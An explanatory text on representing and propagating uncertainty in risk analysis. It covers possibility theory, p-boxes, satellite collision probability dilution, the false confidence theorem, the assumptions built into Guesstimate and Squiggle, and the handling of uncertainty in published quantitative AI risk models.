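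A safe correction for five inputs raises each joint grade from α to 1 − (1 − α)^5 if the experts' errors are independent, or to 5α, capped at 1, if they may be related in any way. For a grade of 0.1, this gives the 41% and 50% in the table. It gives the same values for the second event, so the correction is safe but its bound on joint errors is very loose. Analysts who know more about the dependence can use the method in *Dependent Possibilistic Arithmetic using Copulas* (Gray, Hose and colleagues, 2021), which accepts a fully or partly specified copula.

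### Dependence between the two kinds of input

Both the hybrid method and independent random sets usually assume that the possibilistic inputs are unrelated to the probabilistic ones. This assumption matters even with a single possibilistic input, because the attackers' skill may affect both the damage and the success rates.

| Treatment of d | Chance that L exceeds $5 million |
|---|---|
| triangular probability distribution, independent of the other factors | 15% |
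| possibility triangle, unrelated to the other factors | 3% to 23% |
| possibility triangle, any dependence on the other factors | 0.3% to 38% |
| range of $1 million to $10 million alone | 0.3% to 38% |

The last two rows are the same. If damage may depend on the other factors in any way, adding the expert's best guess of $3 million to the range doesn't change the result for this event, because the cases in which damage is far above the best guess could all be cases in which attacks often succeed.

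Conservative random sets require a separate optimisation for each event and each bound. Combining the inputs two at a time takes less work, but it can make the bounds too wide when there are three or more inputs. Baudrit and Dubois give an example, (X + Y) × Z, in which each input has two nested ranges with a mass of one half each. The result can be 16 or less only if at least two inputs take their wider range. Since an average of 1.5 of the three do this, at least two can do it in at most 75% of cases. Combining the inputs in pairs gives an upper bound of 100%, because it allows each input to move in the opposite direction to both of the others, which is impossible.

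### Contaminated land and drinking water

The hybrid method was first applied at Noyelles-Godault, a metalworking site in northern France where fumes from a factory chimney had contaminated the soil with cadmium. Guyonnet, Dubois and colleagues (2003), in *Prise en compte de l'incertitude dans l'évaluation du risque d'exposition*, estimated the dose that people would absorb by eating vegetables grown there. They had enough soil measurements to give the cadmium concentration a normal distribution at each point on a map. They had only five measurements of cadmium uptake by leeks, so they used possibility distributions for uptake. They also used possibility distributions for vegetable consumption, with 100 to 120 grams a day as the likely amount and 240 as the highest possible.

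The team also turned the possibility distributions into probability distributions of the same shape and ran an ordinary simulation. In that simulation, the dose right beside the chimney had about a 95% chance of being below the tolerable limit of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight per day. The hybrid calculation showed a strong possibility of exceeding the limit near the chimney. A ban on growing vegetables wherever that possibility was above 0.1 or 0.2 would cover about 20 square kilometres.

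That area is probably too large, because the map used the earlier summary. The team advised against setting limits on possibility as strictly as limits on probability. The simulation's 95% is not reliable either, since it depends on distributions the data did not support and on independence between them. A survey of diets would help settle the matter. Even at the highest cadmium content the team considered possible, a 70-kilogram person would have to eat about 180 grams of leeks a day to reach the limit.

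Dubois and Guyonnet illustrate the hybrid method with a solvent in drinking water. The concentration and the years of exposure have probability distributions, while water consumption, days of exposure per year and the solvent's potency have possibility distributions. An ordinary simulation gives a 95% chance that the added cancer risk is below the threshold of 1 in 100,000, while the hybrid method gives a range of 62% to 100%. For decision makers who want a single figure, Dubois and Guyonnet replace each output interval with a weighted average of its ends, giving two-thirds of the weight to the higher risk. This gives an 80% chance that the risk is below the threshold, but the decision maker chooses the weights.

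In a third case, Baudrit and Dubois assessed a plan to clean up lead on a former ironworks site in the south of France. With a target of 300 milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil, an ordinary simulation gave a 30% chance that a child's dose would exceed the World Health Organization's limit. Under the other methods, the chance could be much higher. Baudrit and Dubois recommended a stricter target, though the 30% alone would probably have justified one.

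Engineers have also used the hybrid method to analyse accident sequences at a nuclear plant in Taiwan (cited by Dubois and Guyonnet), and *Uncertainty Analysis of the Adequacy Assessment Model of a Distributed Generation System* (2012) uses it to assess whether a network of small generators can meet demand. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) instead combines probability distributions, p-boxes and plain intervals in models of systems that change over time. An analyst using this framework could enter the expert's damage estimate as an interval, which would lose the best guess, or convert the triangle to a p-box. The p-box would give the same 3% to 23% chance of a loss above $5 million, but it would no longer guarantee that damage has at least a 50% chance of lying between $2 million and $6.5 million.

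## Are wide bounds honest or merely uninformative?

For the network attack, the analyst turned one expert's remark about damage into a probability distribution and got a 15% chance of a loss above $5 million. Turning the same remark into a possibility distribution gave a range of 3% to 23%. Supporters of bounds object that nothing the expert said justifies 15%, while supporters of single distributions object that the company can't do much with a range that wide.

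### The case for bounds

The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote a standard book on imprecise probability in 1991, treated probabilities as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if L exceeds $5 million. Someone with a probability of 15% should be willing to buy it for anything less than 15 cents and sell it for anything more. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 3% and 23% might buy below 3 cents, sell above 23 cents, and refuse to trade in between. Walley did not consider the refusal irrational. The gap between the two prices is wider when the person knows less.

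Using a single distribution removes the gap between the bounds by assuming information that nobody has. Crespo and colleagues add a random quantity to an unknown constant. If the constant is given a uniform distribution, the chance of a total above 1.5 comes out at 12.5%, but the true chance is zero if the constant is 0.5 or less and 50% if it is 1.

Invented distributions can also make an average look more certain than the evidence justifies, because independent variations partly cancel out. Suppose an analyst knows only that each of 100 quantities lies between 0 and 1, and wants their average. Assuming independent uniform distributions gives a 90% range of 0.45 to 0.55, although the average could be anything from 0 to 1. With 10,000 such quantities, the range would be ten times narrower, even though the analyst would know no more about each one.

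In 1996 Ferson and the ecologist Lev Ginzburg argued that ignorance and variability need different methods. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a similar view as an emerging consensus among engineers, while acknowledging that it has opponents. Everyday practice has not caught up with this consensus. Kutej and Rass leave p-boxes and imprecise probability out of their main classification because their review concentrates on methods in common operational use.

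### The case for a single distribution

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. A classic argument for this view also uses bets. If the prices a person sets for bets break the rules of probability, an opponent can combine bets so that the person loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that people will buy and sell a bet at the same price, which Walley denies. Supporters of single distributions reply that people making real decisions often can't refuse to trade. A company offered insurance against the loss at 10 cents per dollar of cover either buys it or goes without, and going without is also a bet.

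They also reply that the narrow range in the example of the 100 quantities comes from assuming independence. An analyst who adds a common parent, such as one unknown bias that affects all 100 quantities, gets a wide range without giving up probability.

Analysts also don't have to invent a distribution, since they can ask an expert for one. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) accept that many distributions fit an expert's few statements, and that choosing one convenient family ignores the rest. They propose a Bayesian method that measures the imprecision in the expert's statements. Like Walley, they think many distributions fit the evidence, but they assign probabilities to those distributions, which Walley would not require.

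### The Sandia challenge problems

In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop in Albuquerque at which participants tried rival methods on the same problems. The problems mixed epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, as Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues (2004), in *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, explain. One set used the formula y = (a + b)^a, with a between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 1 in the simplest version. The methods give very different answers even here:

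| Method | Range of y | Chance that y exceeds 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| exact range | 0.69 to 2 | 0 to 100% |
| interval rules, one step at a time | 0.1 to 2 | 0 to 100% |
| independent uniform distributions | 0.77 to 1.59 (90% range) | 1% |

The second row is too wide because *a* appears twice in the formula. The third is narrow because the analyst has added assumptions of independence and of two distribution shapes.

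In harder versions, several sources gave different ranges for the same quantity. Suppose one expert puts b between 0 and 0.3 and another puts it between 0.7 and 1, while a still has only its range. The chance that y exceeds 1.5 then depends mainly on how the analyst treats the disagreement:

| Treatment of the two experts | Chance that y exceeds 1.5 |
|---|---|
| uniform distributions for a and for each expert's range, averaged | 11% |
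| a mass of one half on each expert's range | 0 to 50% |
| one of them is right, but nobody knows which | 0 to 100% |
| both are right | no answer, because the ranges don't overlap |

These analysts all did the arithmetic correctly, but they answered different questions about the experts, and nothing in the problem indicates which question is the right one.

O'Hagan and Oakley object that the challenge problems don't represent the information analysts can realistically get from experts. An analyst working with a real expert would ask another question. If the expert on b says it has a 50% chance of being below 0.2, the highest possible chance that y exceeds 1.8 falls from 100% to 50%, because y can exceed 1.8 only if b exceeds 0.8. This is a fair criticism of the problems, but it doesn't help when the expert has no more information to give.

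### When worse data makes a satellite look safer

The most serious objection to single distributions comes from satellite operators, who must decide whether to move a satellite to avoid another object. They know the predicted positions and the typical tracking error. The standard method centres a bell curve on the predicted position and calculates how much of its probability falls within the combined radius of the two objects.

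If the tracking error σ is the same in both directions and much larger than the combined radius R, the collision probability is approximately

P = R²/(2σ²) × e^(−r²/(2σ²))

where r is the predicted miss distance. The second factor is never more than 1, so P can't exceed R²/(2σ²), even for two objects predicted to hit each other exactly. For a radius of 10 metres and an error of 100 metres, this maximum is 0.5%. The operator is therefore always at least 99.5% confident of safety.

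Suppose the objects are heading for a direct hit. Because of the tracking error, r varies from one set of measurements to another, and the second factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Operators commonly dismiss an encounter if P is below 1 in 10,000. With a tracking error of 100 metres, P is below that threshold when the second factor is below 0.02, so they dismiss 2% of direct hits. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, got the same 2% from 10,000 simulated predictions. The table extends the calculation to other tracking errors, using the exact formula for the first row.

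| Tracking error | Highest possible P | Direct hits dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 39% | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100 metres | 0.5% | 2% |
| 500 metres | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.005% | all |

With bad enough data, the calculated probability of a collision is so low that the operator never moves the satellite. Engineers call this probability dilution. An article in Aerospace America's *Needed* argues that it makes no sense for an event to become less probable as people know less about it, and that probabilities should represent only randomness.

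### The false confidence theorem

In *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019) prove that a similar weakness affects every method that describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution with a bounded density. Whatever the true value is, there is a false statement to which the method gives at least 99% confidence in at least 95% of data sets. The same holds for any other pair of percentages below 100%.

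The proof uses a tiny interval around the true value, so the statement "the quantity lies outside this interval" is false. But a bounded density can put only a little probability on such an interval, so it assigns the false statement a probability close to 1.

Martin concedes in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019) that the theorem proves only that affected statements exist, and that nobody would care about most of them. The satellite case matters because the affected statement, "the objects will miss each other", is exactly what the operator wants to know.

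Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the problem is worse for products and ratios of unknown quantities. In one example, the two true values are 10 and 1, so their product is 10. The analyst has one measurement of each, drawn uniformly between zero and the true value, and uses a standard prior. In essentially every data set, the analysis assigns less than half the probability to the interval from 4 to 16, even though that interval contains the true product and is wider than the product is large.

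Martin's remedy is to drop the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) recommends beliefs built from nested sets, like the possibility distributions of the previous section. For the satellites, the possibility of a position is e^(−s²/(2σ²)), where s is its distance from the predicted position, and the possibility of a collision is the highest possibility of any position within the 10-metre circle. With an error σ of 1,000 metres and a predicted miss of 500 metres, the possibility of a collision is 89%, while the standard method gives a probability of 0.004%.

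The necessity of a collision is zero, so the bounds run from 0 to 89%. Even so, an operator who dismisses encounters only when the upper bound is below 1% is guaranteed to dismiss at most 1% of real collisions, however poor the tracking. Carpenter and colleagues use the upper bound as a p-value, a measure of how well the data fit a collision, and warn against reading it as the probability of one.

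### The Bayesian replies

Bayesians answer that low collision probabilities are usually right. In the comments on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, one reader points out that a person who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still safely predict that they won't win. Another compares the proof to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain the bullet would land outside that circle.

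The two sides are quoting different error rates. Both are correct, and an operator choosing a rule needs to know both. With a tracking error of 1,000 metres, the standard method dismisses every real collision. But if objects pass each other at random positions, only about 1 in 20,000 encounters with a predicted miss distance of zero ends in a collision, so an operator would have to move satellites about 20,000 times to prevent one.

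Another reply is that the prior is at fault. Carpenter and colleagues show that the standard method amounts to assuming, before any tracking, that all positions in an infinite plane are equally likely. Gelman (2015) argues in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* that such flat priors tend to produce conclusions that are too strong, and that adding real information weakens those conclusions. Gelman's example is a survey linking parents' looks to the sex of their children. Suppose the survey finds that the share of daughters is 8 percentage points higher in one group, with a standard error of 3. A flat prior gives a 99.6% chance that the group really does have a higher share of daughters. If earlier research suggests that such differences are typically about 0.3 points in either direction, the chance falls to about 60%.

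For satellites, however, a better prior is hard to find. Carpenter and colleagues limited the flat prior to the region operators screen and concluded that this would usually change little. They also estimated a prior from past encounters, but its typical miss distances were surprisingly small, possibly because of numerical problems.

Probability distributions can also avoid the fault if the analyst constructs them differently. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) works directly with the distance between the objects, instead of starting from flat priors on the two coordinates. The 90% intervals from the resulting confidence distribution contain the true distance 90% of the time. In one example, the objects collide if they come within 2 units, the true distance is 1.99, and the measured distance is 5 with an error of 2.5. The usual method gives a 90% range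 of 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision. The confidence distribution gives 0 to 8.63, with 22% confidence in a collision. The coverage guarantee applies to intervals of distance, but not to every other quantity calculated from the same distribution.

### The price of caution

NASA's collision-avoidance team knows about dilution and still uses the standard probability. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept that a low probability based on poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to judging that two cars are probably not side by side when all you know is that both are somewhere in a large car park.

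They then tested the alternatives on about 11,000 encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before the closest approach, the standard rule required 48 manoeuvres. The number rose to 95 under a rule based on the highest probability that better tracking could produce, and to 364 under a rule that the 95% uncertainty region must stay clear of the other object. Every manoeuvre interrupts scientific work and carries a small risk, such as a stuck thruster. They also note that about 95% of potential collisions involve debris too small to track, a risk that operators accept whenever they launch. They therefore treat an encounter with poor data as part of that accepted risk.

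Hejduk later joined Carpenter's team, which compared the standard probability with p-values on simulated collisions and near misses based on 19,317 real encounters. For the same share of missed collisions, the p-values gave fewer false alarms. The number of false alarms that result from caution therefore depends partly on which cautious method the operator uses.

### When a wide bound is enough

To tell whether a wide bound is useful, the analyst has to compare it with a decision. The bound from 0 to 0.48 on a large loss in the herd inspection study, for example, looks useless by itself.

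Suppose the company has only ranges for n and d, as in the p-box example, and can buy the safeguard that halves L. The safeguard then saves between $77,000 and $7.7 million a year. The company should buy it if it costs $50,000 a year, but not if it costs $10 million a year. Neither decision requires a narrower range, even though this one covers a factor of 100.

At a price of $2 million a year, the range no longer settles the question:

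| Assumption about n and d | Mean cost without the safeguard | Mean cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| both at the bottom of their ranges | $0.15 million | $2.1 million |
| log-uniform and independent | $2.35 million | $3.2 million |
| uniform and independent | $4.6 million | $4.3 million |
| both at the top of their ranges | $15.3 million | $9.7 million |

An analyst who chose log-uniform distributions would advise against the safeguard, while one who chose uniform distributions would recommend it. Each report would give a clear answer without showing that it came from the analyst's choice of distribution.

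The bounds show that the evidence is insufficient and what evidence is missing. The safeguard pays for itself if n × d is more than about $260 million a year. If the company learns that it faces at least 40 attempts a year and that each successful attack costs at least $7 million, it should buy the safeguard, even without a distribution for either factor.

If the company has to decide without more evidence, it needs a decision rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) discusses several. Γ-maximin chooses the option with the best worst case. Here it favours the safeguard, whose worst case is $9.7 million, compared with $15.3 million without it. Minimax regret chooses the option that could waste the least money relative to the better choice. Not buying could waste $5.7 million and buying could waste $1.9 million, so this rule also favours the safeguard. Other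 rules only remove options that are never best, so here they remove neither.

Worst-case rules can be too cautious. Under Γ-maximin, the company would still buy the safeguard at $7 million a year, although it would pay for itself only if n and d were both near the top of their ranges. With the safeguard at the $2 million price, the rule also gives further study no value, because the worst case is the same with or without a study and the company would buy the safeguard either way. Perfect knowledge of n × d would be worth between nothing and $1.4 million a year, depending on which distribution within the ranges is used. Iskandar recommends reporting this range separately from the value under the chosen rule, because the two measure different things.

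### Narrowing the bounds

A little information can narrow bounds a lot. The ranges alone put no limit on the chance that L exceeds $62.5 million. Suppose the company learns that L averages $2.35 million across many similar companies, and that each one's L lies within the same limits of $10,000 and $125 million. At most 3.7% of these companies can then have an L above $62.5 million, because a larger share would push the average above $2.35 million.

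Knowing the direction of a dependence can help as much. If two safety barriers each fail 1% of the time, they could fail together up to 1% of the time. But if staff take extra care of one barrier whenever the other is out of service, so that one failure makes the other less likely, the chance that both fail is at most 0.01%. Knowing that the dependence is positive leaves the upper limit at 1%.

Some bounds are wide only because the analyst has left out known information. The analyst can check for this by describing what would have to happen at each end. The highest L in the network attack, $125 million, requires 12.5 successful attacks a year at $10 million each, year after year. The company would surely change its defences after the first few. If so, losses would not stay that high, and the analyst should add the response to the model instead of reporting the bound. An endpoint should stay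 in the range if nobody can explain why it is impossible.

### When learning widens the bounds

More information doesn't always narrow bounds. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, so the chance of heads is exactly one half. An attack unconnected to the coin is also under way, and its chance of success, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. A colleague who knows both outcomes then reveals that either the coin landed heads and the attack succeeded, or the coin landed tails and the attack failed.

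The chance of heads and success is p/2, and the chance of tails and failure is (1 − p)/2. These add up to one half whatever p is, so the chance of heads, given a match, is p. The chance of heads was exactly 50% before the news, and now it could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the colleague had said the outcomes didn't match, the chance of heads would be 1 − p, which is just as uncertain. When the range widens whichever report arrives, the effect is called dilation.

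Critics find it absurd that someone should become less certain whatever the news is, and might even pay not to hear it. Defenders reply that the news links the coin to an attack nobody understands, so people now know no more about the coin than they do about the attack. A Bayesian with a symmetrical distribution for p would keep the chance of heads at 50%, which is reasonable for a single bet. But if p is really 0.9 and the situation is repeated many times, 90% of the matching tosses will be heads, and the Bayesian's 50% will be wrong until the results come in.

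### Testing the choice

Where the same kind of decision comes up often, people can test the two approaches. Satellite operators can count false alarms, simulate missed collisions, and choose the rule with the better record. Analysts can also check an expert's past distributions against outcomes. If they have matched on many comparable questions, the company has good reason to use the expert's next distribution unchanged. It doesn't have that reason if the expert has no record, or if the expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time.

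For a one-off decision, the analyst can calculate the result both with bounds and with a single distribution. If every distribution that fits the evidence leads to the same choice, the company can report either result. If the choice depends on the distribution, the company has to gather the missing evidence or state openly whose judgement determined the choice.

An analyst can also report a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites some consensus among risk researchers that this is more informative and trustworthy than combining the probability with other statements of uncertainty. But the company can't use a rating of "weak" to decide whether a $2 million safeguard is worth buying, because the rating doesn't show how far the probability might move. The paper also offers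 a way to explain intervals to people who dislike them. A chance of 25% to 50% means that the event is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

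## What do Guesstimate and Squiggle compute, and what do they assume?

Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet, and Squiggle, a small programming language, can give an analyst an output range in minutes if one distribution per input is enough. Both accept a range such as "10 to 100" instead of a single number. They then sample from a distribution for each range and combine the samples, so people can build a model without noticing which assumptions they have made.

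### The tools and their makers

Ozzie Gooen created Guesstimate and in 2019 founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that developed Squiggle and now runs Guesstimate. Gooen mainly wanted to help researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and often compares them using rough numerical estimates.

A Guesstimate model is a grid of cells, as Guesstimate's *Introduction* explains. Each cell has a name and a value, which can be a number, a range, a list of data or a formula that refers to other cells. A Squiggle model is a short program. *Squigglepy* offers many of Squiggle's functions in Python.

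QURI has stopped developing both tools. In June 2026 Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would build nothing new but would keep the tools running with security updates, and had enough funding to do so for at least four years. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, and QURI has no full-time employees left.

One of QURI's last large projects was Squiggle AI, in which a language model turns a question in plain English into a Squiggle program, runs it and fixes the errors. In the first version, a run took up to three minutes and cost at most 35 cents. The tool cut the time Gooen needed to build a model from two or three hours to 10–30 minutes. By January 2026, QURI had upgraded it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

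The developers told users of the first version not to trust its input distributions, which were often highly overconfident, and found that separate runs often gave very different results. Even when runs agree, that is weak evidence that they are right. Two runs on a European rule that bottle caps must stay attached to their bottles both estimated the cost at about €5.1 billion and the gain at roughly 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. Gooen thought the estimates of the gain were wildly overconfident if they were meant to include sea life.

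### What "10 to 100" means

In Squiggle, "10 to 100" is shorthand for a lognormal distribution with a 5% quantile of 10 and a 95% quantile of 100, according to the language's documentation page *Dist*.

Gooen's launch post, *Guesstimate*, explains that the ends of a Guesstimate range are also the 5% and 95% quantiles. But Guesstimate's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists normal, lognormal, uniform and beta distributions for such inputs, so a reader has to check which one a cell uses. A normal distribution with the same two quantiles has a mean of 55 attempts, compared with 40.4 for the lognormal. The normal also gives a 2% chance of a negative number of attempts.

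Guesstimate draws 5,000 samples for each uncertain expression. To multiply two cells, it multiplies their samples in pairs, as Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations* describes. Squiggle users can choose the number of samples.

Squiggle displays a result as a smooth curve fitted to the samples. If the result is heavily skewed, Squiggle fits the curve to the logarithms of the samples, which *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes as often more accurate than a histogram. The curve can look more precise than it is, because with 1,000 samples only ten lie in the top 1%.

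### The network attack as a program

Here is the five-factor example in Squiggle, with damage in millions of dollars:

```
attempts = 10 to 100
p1 = 0.1 to 0.5
p2 = 0.1 to 0.5
p3 = 0.1 to 0.5
damage = 1 to 10
loss = attempts * p1 * p2 * p3 * damage
[mean(loss), quantile(loss, 0.05), quantile(loss, 0.95)]
```

Each of the first five lines creates a lognormal distribution and stores a list of samples from it. The sixth line multiplies together the first sample from each list, then the second sample from each, and so on. The last line reports the mean and the ends of the 90% range.

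Apart from sampling error, the mean is $2.6 million and the range is $0.13 million to $9.5 million, close to the earlier results for log-uniform factors ($2.35 million and $0.145 million to $8.6 million). But the chance of a loss above $62.5 million is now about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 17,000 before, because the typed ranges no longer limit the factors.

### Values outside the typed range

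A tenth of the samples for each input fall outside its range by design. With five inputs, at least one is outside its range in 41% of runs. About 1 run in 240 has more than 200 attempts, twice the upper end of that input's range. If the company knows that an attack cannot cost more than $10 million, the model's author can write `truncateRight(1 to 10, 10)`, which discards samples above 10 and draws replacements from the rest of the distribution.

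An expert might also have meant the ends as 10% and 90% quantiles. QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* introduced a syntax for this, `lognormal({p10: 10, p90: 100})`. Using it for all five factors raises the mean loss from $2.6 million to $4.5 million.

The lower end of a range can cause more trouble than the upper one. Squiggle rejects "0 to 100" because a lognormal cannot include zero, so an author may type a very small number instead:

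| Typed range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 31.6 | 40.4 |
| 1 to 100 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.1 to 100 | 3.2 | 29 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.001 to 100 | 0.32 | 144 |

Someone who types 0.001 as the lower end of the range, because there may be hardly any attacks, gets a mean above the top of the range. Lowering the bottom end widens the distribution on both sides, and the mean of a wide lognormal depends mostly on its upper tail. In the last row, half of the mean comes from the highest 1 in 4,300 values. A run with 1,000 samples has a 79% chance of containing none of them, so the displayed mean will usually be far below the distribution's true mean, and may happen to look reasonable.

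### Probabilities above 1

Squiggle does not limit p1 to values below 1. With "0.1 to 0.5", values above 1 are too rare to affect the result much, but they become more common as the range approaches 1. *What is estimational programming*, which compares Squiggle with Python and Guesstimate, enters an efficiency as "0.75 to 0.95", and about 0.9% of samples from that distribution exceed 1. For "0.5 to 0.99", the share is 4.5%.

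Truncating each distribution at 1 removes the impossible values and lowers the mean loss by only about 1%. Using `beta(3.5, 9)`, the earlier beta fit to the same quantiles, for all three probabilities has a larger effect because its mean is 0.28 instead of 0.25. The mean loss rises to $3.6 million and the 95% quantile to about $13 million. Both versions match what the expert said, so an author who reports only one should say why.

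### Rare losses and sampling noise

The typical sampling error in the mean loss is about $175,000 with 1,000 samples and $78,000 with Guesstimate's 5,000. That is accurate enough for most purposes, given how uncertain the inputs are.

A few thousand samples are too few to estimate the probability of rare losses accurately. With 1,000 samples, the program has a 36% chance of producing no loss above $62.5 million, in which case it would report the probability of such a loss as zero. With 5,000 samples, it would usually produce between one and nine such losses, so two people running the same model could get probabilities that differ several-fold. Squiggle users can raise the sample count, but the model then runs more slowly.

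### Reusing a variable and retyping it

The program above types "0.1 to 0.5" three times, which creates three independent sets of samples. If the same unknown sets all three probabilities, the author should define it once and reuse it:

```
p = 0.1 to 0.5
loss = attempts * p * p * p * damage
```

Every run now multiplies one value of p by itself, and the three steps move together exactly. For partial dependence, the author can add a common parent:

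```
skill = 0.566 to 1.77
p1 = skill * (0.127 to 0.395)
p2 = skill * (0.127 to 0.395)
p3 = skill * (0.127 to 0.395)
```

In these ranges, each probability still has 5% and 95% quantiles of 0.1 and 0.5, and the logarithms of any two have a correlation of 0.5.

| How the program defines the three probabilities | Mean loss | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| range typed three times | $2.6 million | $9.5 million |
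| separate ranges multiplied by a shared skill | $3.7 million | $14 million |
| one variable used three times | $5.4 million | $21 million |

Nuño Sempere, a former QURI researcher, gives a smaller example in the notes to *squiggle.c*, a C library for such estimates. If b is twice a, then b divided by a must be 2. But in a version of the program printed in *FOLK WISDOM*, the line for b doubles a new draw from a's distribution, and the ratio comes out at 19.68.

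A Squiggle program can seem to reuse a variable when it doesn't. For example, `p() = 0.1 to 0.5` defines a function that makes new draws every time the program calls it, so `p() * p()` multiplies independent values. That would be right for investment returns in two unrelated years, but wrong for one unknown rate of return that applies to both. The format of the distribution can matter too. According to *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?*, a discussion of an older version, Squiggle could keep track of a repeated variable only if it was stored as samples. Samples are now the default, but an author can still choose another format by writing `Sym.` before the name of the distribution.

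Treating separately typed ranges as independent is probably the most harmful default, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. In an early Guesstimate example, the estimate of venture capital lost in failed companies was $22 billion to $39 billion. One critic objected that the number of deals and the money raised per deal both depend on how well the industry is doing, and that losses in a crash could easily be ten times as high.

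### Estimates about AI

QURI's examples of Squiggle AI include a model of whether the next decade will see an "AGI Manhattan Project", a huge government effort to build AI with general abilities like a person's. The model gives a 24% chance, most of which comes from scenarios in which a crisis prompts the effort. A language model supplied the underlying probabilities, so the result is better read as a first draft of an argument than as a forecast. A reader could learn more from changing the assumed chance of a crisis, or from asking Squiggle AI the same question several times, than from the 24% figure.

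One team did similar work in Analytica, a commercial program that represents a model as a diagram of linked variables. They turned Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI into an interactive model and invited readers to enter their own assumptions.

### Spreadsheet add-ins, Analytica and software for p-boxes

Analytica makes the choice of distribution more visible because the user has to name the lognormal and give its parameters. Analytica's *Log-normal distribution* shows how to calculate these from a median and a 95% quantile. For the number of attempts, the user would write `LogNormal(31.6, 2.01)`, where 2.01 is the factor corresponding to one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

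Crystal Ball, an Excel add-in, lets users choose which percentiles their inputs represent, as Oracle's *Using Alternate Parameter Sets* explains. Guesstimate recommends Crystal Ball for more rigorous analysis, and suggests trying out ideas in Guesstimate first, then rebuilding the best model in Crystal Ball.

An analyst who wants bounds instead of a single distribution needs different software. RAMAS Risk Calc, which Ferson developed with colleagues, does arithmetic with intervals and p-boxes and lets the analyst leave the dependence between inputs unspecified. UncertaintyQuantification.jl, a newer package for the programming language Julia, can also run slow engineering models. It handles p-boxes in both of the ways described earlier, by searching over the parameters of a known distribution or by taking random cuts across the box.

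Its developers test both methods on the sum of two quantities. One is between −1 and 1, and the other follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 2. A failure occurs if the sum is −9 or less. The exact chance of failure is between practically zero and 3.2 in 100,000. The search found both limits, while the random cuts put the upper limit at 3.9 in 100,000. The exact upper limit is the same for both methods here, so the difference is sampling error.

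For a simple model, Squiggle can produce a p-box with two runs. If the company has only ranges for attempts and damage, the analyst sets both to their lowest values in one run and to their highest in the other. Because the loss rises with both, the two output curves are the edges of the p-box.

### Reading a published model

Readers can change the numbers in a public Guesstimate model without affecting the author's copy, and they can edit and rerun a Squiggle program if they have its text. They can therefore test a published estimate in a few minutes.

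I would first check the inputs that could share a cause. If several probabilities depend on the same attackers' capability, the reader can replace them with one reused variable and see how far the mean and upper quantile move. If the difference would change the decision, the author needs to explain why the inputs are independent.

The author should say who supplied each range, whether that person understood it as a 90% interval, and whether a language model wrote any of the ranges. Ranges with a tiny lower end and probabilities whose upper end is close to 1 are worth checking again.

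The headline figure should be labelled as a mean or a median. If it is the chance of a rare event, the reader should check how many samples it came from, then rerun the model with a hundred times as many.

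## How do published AI risk models handle uncertainty?

The nonprofit SaferAI has published one of the first attempts to carry uncertainty through a quantitative model of AI risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how much harm people could do with the help of a large language model. Their formula resembles the network attack, with the number of attempts split in two:

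expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The split matters because AI could attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. The probability of success is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each step of the attack. For cyberattacks, the steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

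### From experts' answers to a distribution of damage

The analysts first estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident data and case studies. This is the baseline. They then estimate the same factors for attackers with AI:

1. They pair each factor with a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI, and rank the tasks by difficulty.
2. They ask each expert what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest one that the attackers' AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty.
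3. The expert answers in the four-step format described earlier, with a range, a best guess and a level of confidence. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually.
4. A program fits a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity, such as the number of actors.
5. In every run, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the expected annual damage.

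The fitting in step 4 can change the estimates. In a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline chance that attackers manage to run their code on the victim's machines has a 90% range of 20% to 90% and a most likely value of 50%. Like a lognormal, a beta distribution generally can't match all three numbers. With α = 2.5 and β = 2, it comes close to both ends of the range but peaks at 60% rather than 50%.

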